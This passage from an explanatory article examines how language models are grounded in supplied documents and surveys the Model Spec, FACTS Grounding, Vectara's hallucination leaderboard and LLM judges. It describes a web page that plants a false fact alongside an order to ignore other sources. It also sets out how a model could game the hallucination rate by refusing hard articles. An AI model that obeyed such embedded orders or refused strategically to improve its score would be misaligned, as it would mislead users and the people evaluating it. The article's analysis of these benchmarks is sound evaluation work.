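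This approach works less well when the search finds nothing useful. The prompt then contains text that looks like a source but doesn't answer the question, and the model may say so, recall an answer or invent one.

Some products, such as Google's NotebookLM, restrict the search to documents the user uploads. This keeps unwanted web pages out of the context, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training. Suppose a user uploads a biography that omits its subject's birth year and asks for the year. The grounded answer is that the biography doesn't give it. A model that recalls the right year has made a grounding error, although the user would probably be pleased with the answer and have no reason to notice.

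Citation features attach a passage to each statement to help the reader check whether the passage supports it. Cohere, the developer of Command R+, offers grounded generation of this kind. However, a citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from, as Command R+'s response to planted words showed.

These methods are mainly for keeping a model to a supplied text. The nearest equivalent for recitation is a filter that blocks copied text, which prevents recitation instead of selecting it. For invention, products mostly rely on the user to ask for a story.

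### Rules written by developers

Some developers also write down how their models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec covers conflicting instructions and sets defaults for honesty, factuality and style, among other things (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

Two parts of the Spec are relevant to the task mode. One is the *chain of command*, which ranks the sources of instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes the ranking in the 2024 version. The platform's rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer, the user and finally tools such as web search. If a developer wants answers only from the manuals and a user asks for general knowledge, the developer's instruction prevails. The ranking therefore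 determines who chooses the mode, although it doesn't mention modes.

The other is the use of defaults, which developers and users can override. If factuality is a default, a request for a story would presumably override it for that story. This is a sensible way to permit invention without an explicit mode, but the model has to work out how much of its reply the request covers.

The 2024 version also has a rule that, by default, a model should treat instructions inside quoted text as information, not as orders. This protects the model from commands hidden in a document, but whether the document's facts are reliable is a separate question that the rule does not settle. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The capital of France is London" and an order to ignore all other sources. The rule lets the model disregard the order, but does not determine whether it should answer London, as the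 page says, or Paris, which is correct.

A model may not follow a published rule, so OpenAI has released a set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe introduced in March 2026, to measure how closely its models follow the Spec. Such tests could show whether a model applies a default for factuality, but a good average score across many kinds of rule would be weak evidence of how well the model chooses between a supplied document and its memory.

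### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

Public leaderboards measure how well models keep to supplied documents. One of the best known, FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024), has 1,719 examples, each combining a document, an instruction to use only that document, and a request such as a summary. Other language models judge the replies. They first reject any that do not properly address the request, then check whether the document fully supports the rest. Without the first check, a model could score well by writing a single vague sentence that the document supports.

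Google DeepMind (2025) published a second version in December as part of a suite that also tests factual recall, web search and questions about images. The suite's scores help to distinguish abilities that a single measure of factuality would combine. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* describes the division as one between "contextual factuality", based on supplied data, and "world knowledge factuality", based on memory or the web. But a model that answers from a web page also works from a text in its context, so the second category covers two task modes.

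Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score at launch, 68.8%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the search test with 85.56% and the recall test with 78.93%. So the best model at recall was not the best at grounding, which fits the earlier contrast between Claude 4.5 Opus and o3 in Cheng and colleagues' results.

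GPT-5.2 failed on almost a quarter of the grounding examples, although each one supplied a document and told the model to use it. A reply fails if it draws on outside knowledge, but also if it misreads the document, invents a detail or does not address the request. The score combines these failures, so a developer cannot tell from it how often the model chose the wrong source.

### Vectara's leaderboard

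Vectara's test is simpler. Each model summarises a set of articles using the strict prompt described above, and Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate is their share of all completed summaries.

Vectara introduced a harder version in late 2025 because the leading models had become difficult to tell apart on the old one. The new version has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. They include an easy first-person account of panic attacks and a hard page from a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. Models hallucinated more on difficult articles, and generally more on long ones.

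Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest error rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, at 13.6%, did not make the top 25, although it led the FACTS suite overall at about the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These models now have successors, so the figures should not be taken as current error rates.

Vectara calls several of the models with high rates "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. These models may add conclusions that the passage doesn't contain, or they may write in a less literal style. The detector may also be marking reasonable inferences as errors. The published results can't separate these explanations.

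Refusals complicate the ranking further. Vectara excludes them from the hallucination rate, reports them separately, and left models that answered less than 95% of the time out of its top 25. A model could still lower its rate by refusing. Suppose it would hallucinate on 773 of 7,731 articles, a rate of 10%. If it refused 386 of those 773 and summarised all the other articles, its rate would fall to 5.3% and it would still meet the 95% threshold. No real model could predict its hallucinations that accurately, but one that often declines hard articles would gain some of this advantage.

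### Judges that are also language models

Automatic judges can grade thousands of replies, but their mistakes affect the score. With more than 7,700 articles, chance alone would rarely move a 10% rate by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Adding more articles doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes repeatedly. If HHEM tends to reject accurate paraphrases, a model that copies whole sentences will look more faithful than one that paraphrases them accurately.

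A single cut-off also treats minor and serious errors alike: a summary that gets a minor date wrong counts the same as one that reverses the article's conclusion if both score below 0.5. A true detail from outside the article may also count against a model, so readers can easily mistake the "hallucination rate" for a rate of false statements.

The choice of judge can also change the ranking. An April 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used version 2.1 of HHEM and kept the rankings from version 1.0 on a separate page. Vectara also ranked one of its own models on the leaderboard. The company has a commercial interest in showing that the problem persists, because it sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and it recommends both at the end of its announcement of the new test. It keeps the new articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models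 on the test but prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's verdicts.

Google likewise runs a leaderboard on which its own models compete. OpenAI led the grounding test in March 2026, which is some evidence that the test doesn't simply favour Google, though the choice of examples and judges could still affect the results in less obvious ways.

HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* reports a test of 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. The test scored output that contradicts reality separately from output that departs from the context. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Auto took the first two places, with the Claude 4 Opus models close behind. GPT-5's results differ from those in Vectara's comparison, perhaps because the HKU test used Chinese, set different tasks or also counted factual errors. A developer choosing a model for English contracts should therefore test it on English contracts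 rather than rely on its rank in either comparison.

### From a grounding score to a test of control

Despite their faults, the leaderboards measure how often models make errors on documents that people actually use, such as news articles and technical manuals, which experiments with planted falsehoods cannot do. Augenstein's warning that knowledge conflicts are rare in real documents applies much less to the leaderboards than to those experiments.

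The same realism limits what a good score can show. Most statements in an ordinary document agree with what the model has already learned, so it is rarely possible to tell from a faithful summary whether the model used the document or its prior knowledge. The summary also isn't evidence that the model could say which one it used.

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's test also only instruct the model to use the document. A model that always follows supplied text would do well on both, even if it could never set the text aside. To test control, an experimenter could take the same articles, change one fact in each that the model reliably knows, and measure pair accuracy as Minder and colleagues did. A developer would need such results before offering users a switch between document and memory.
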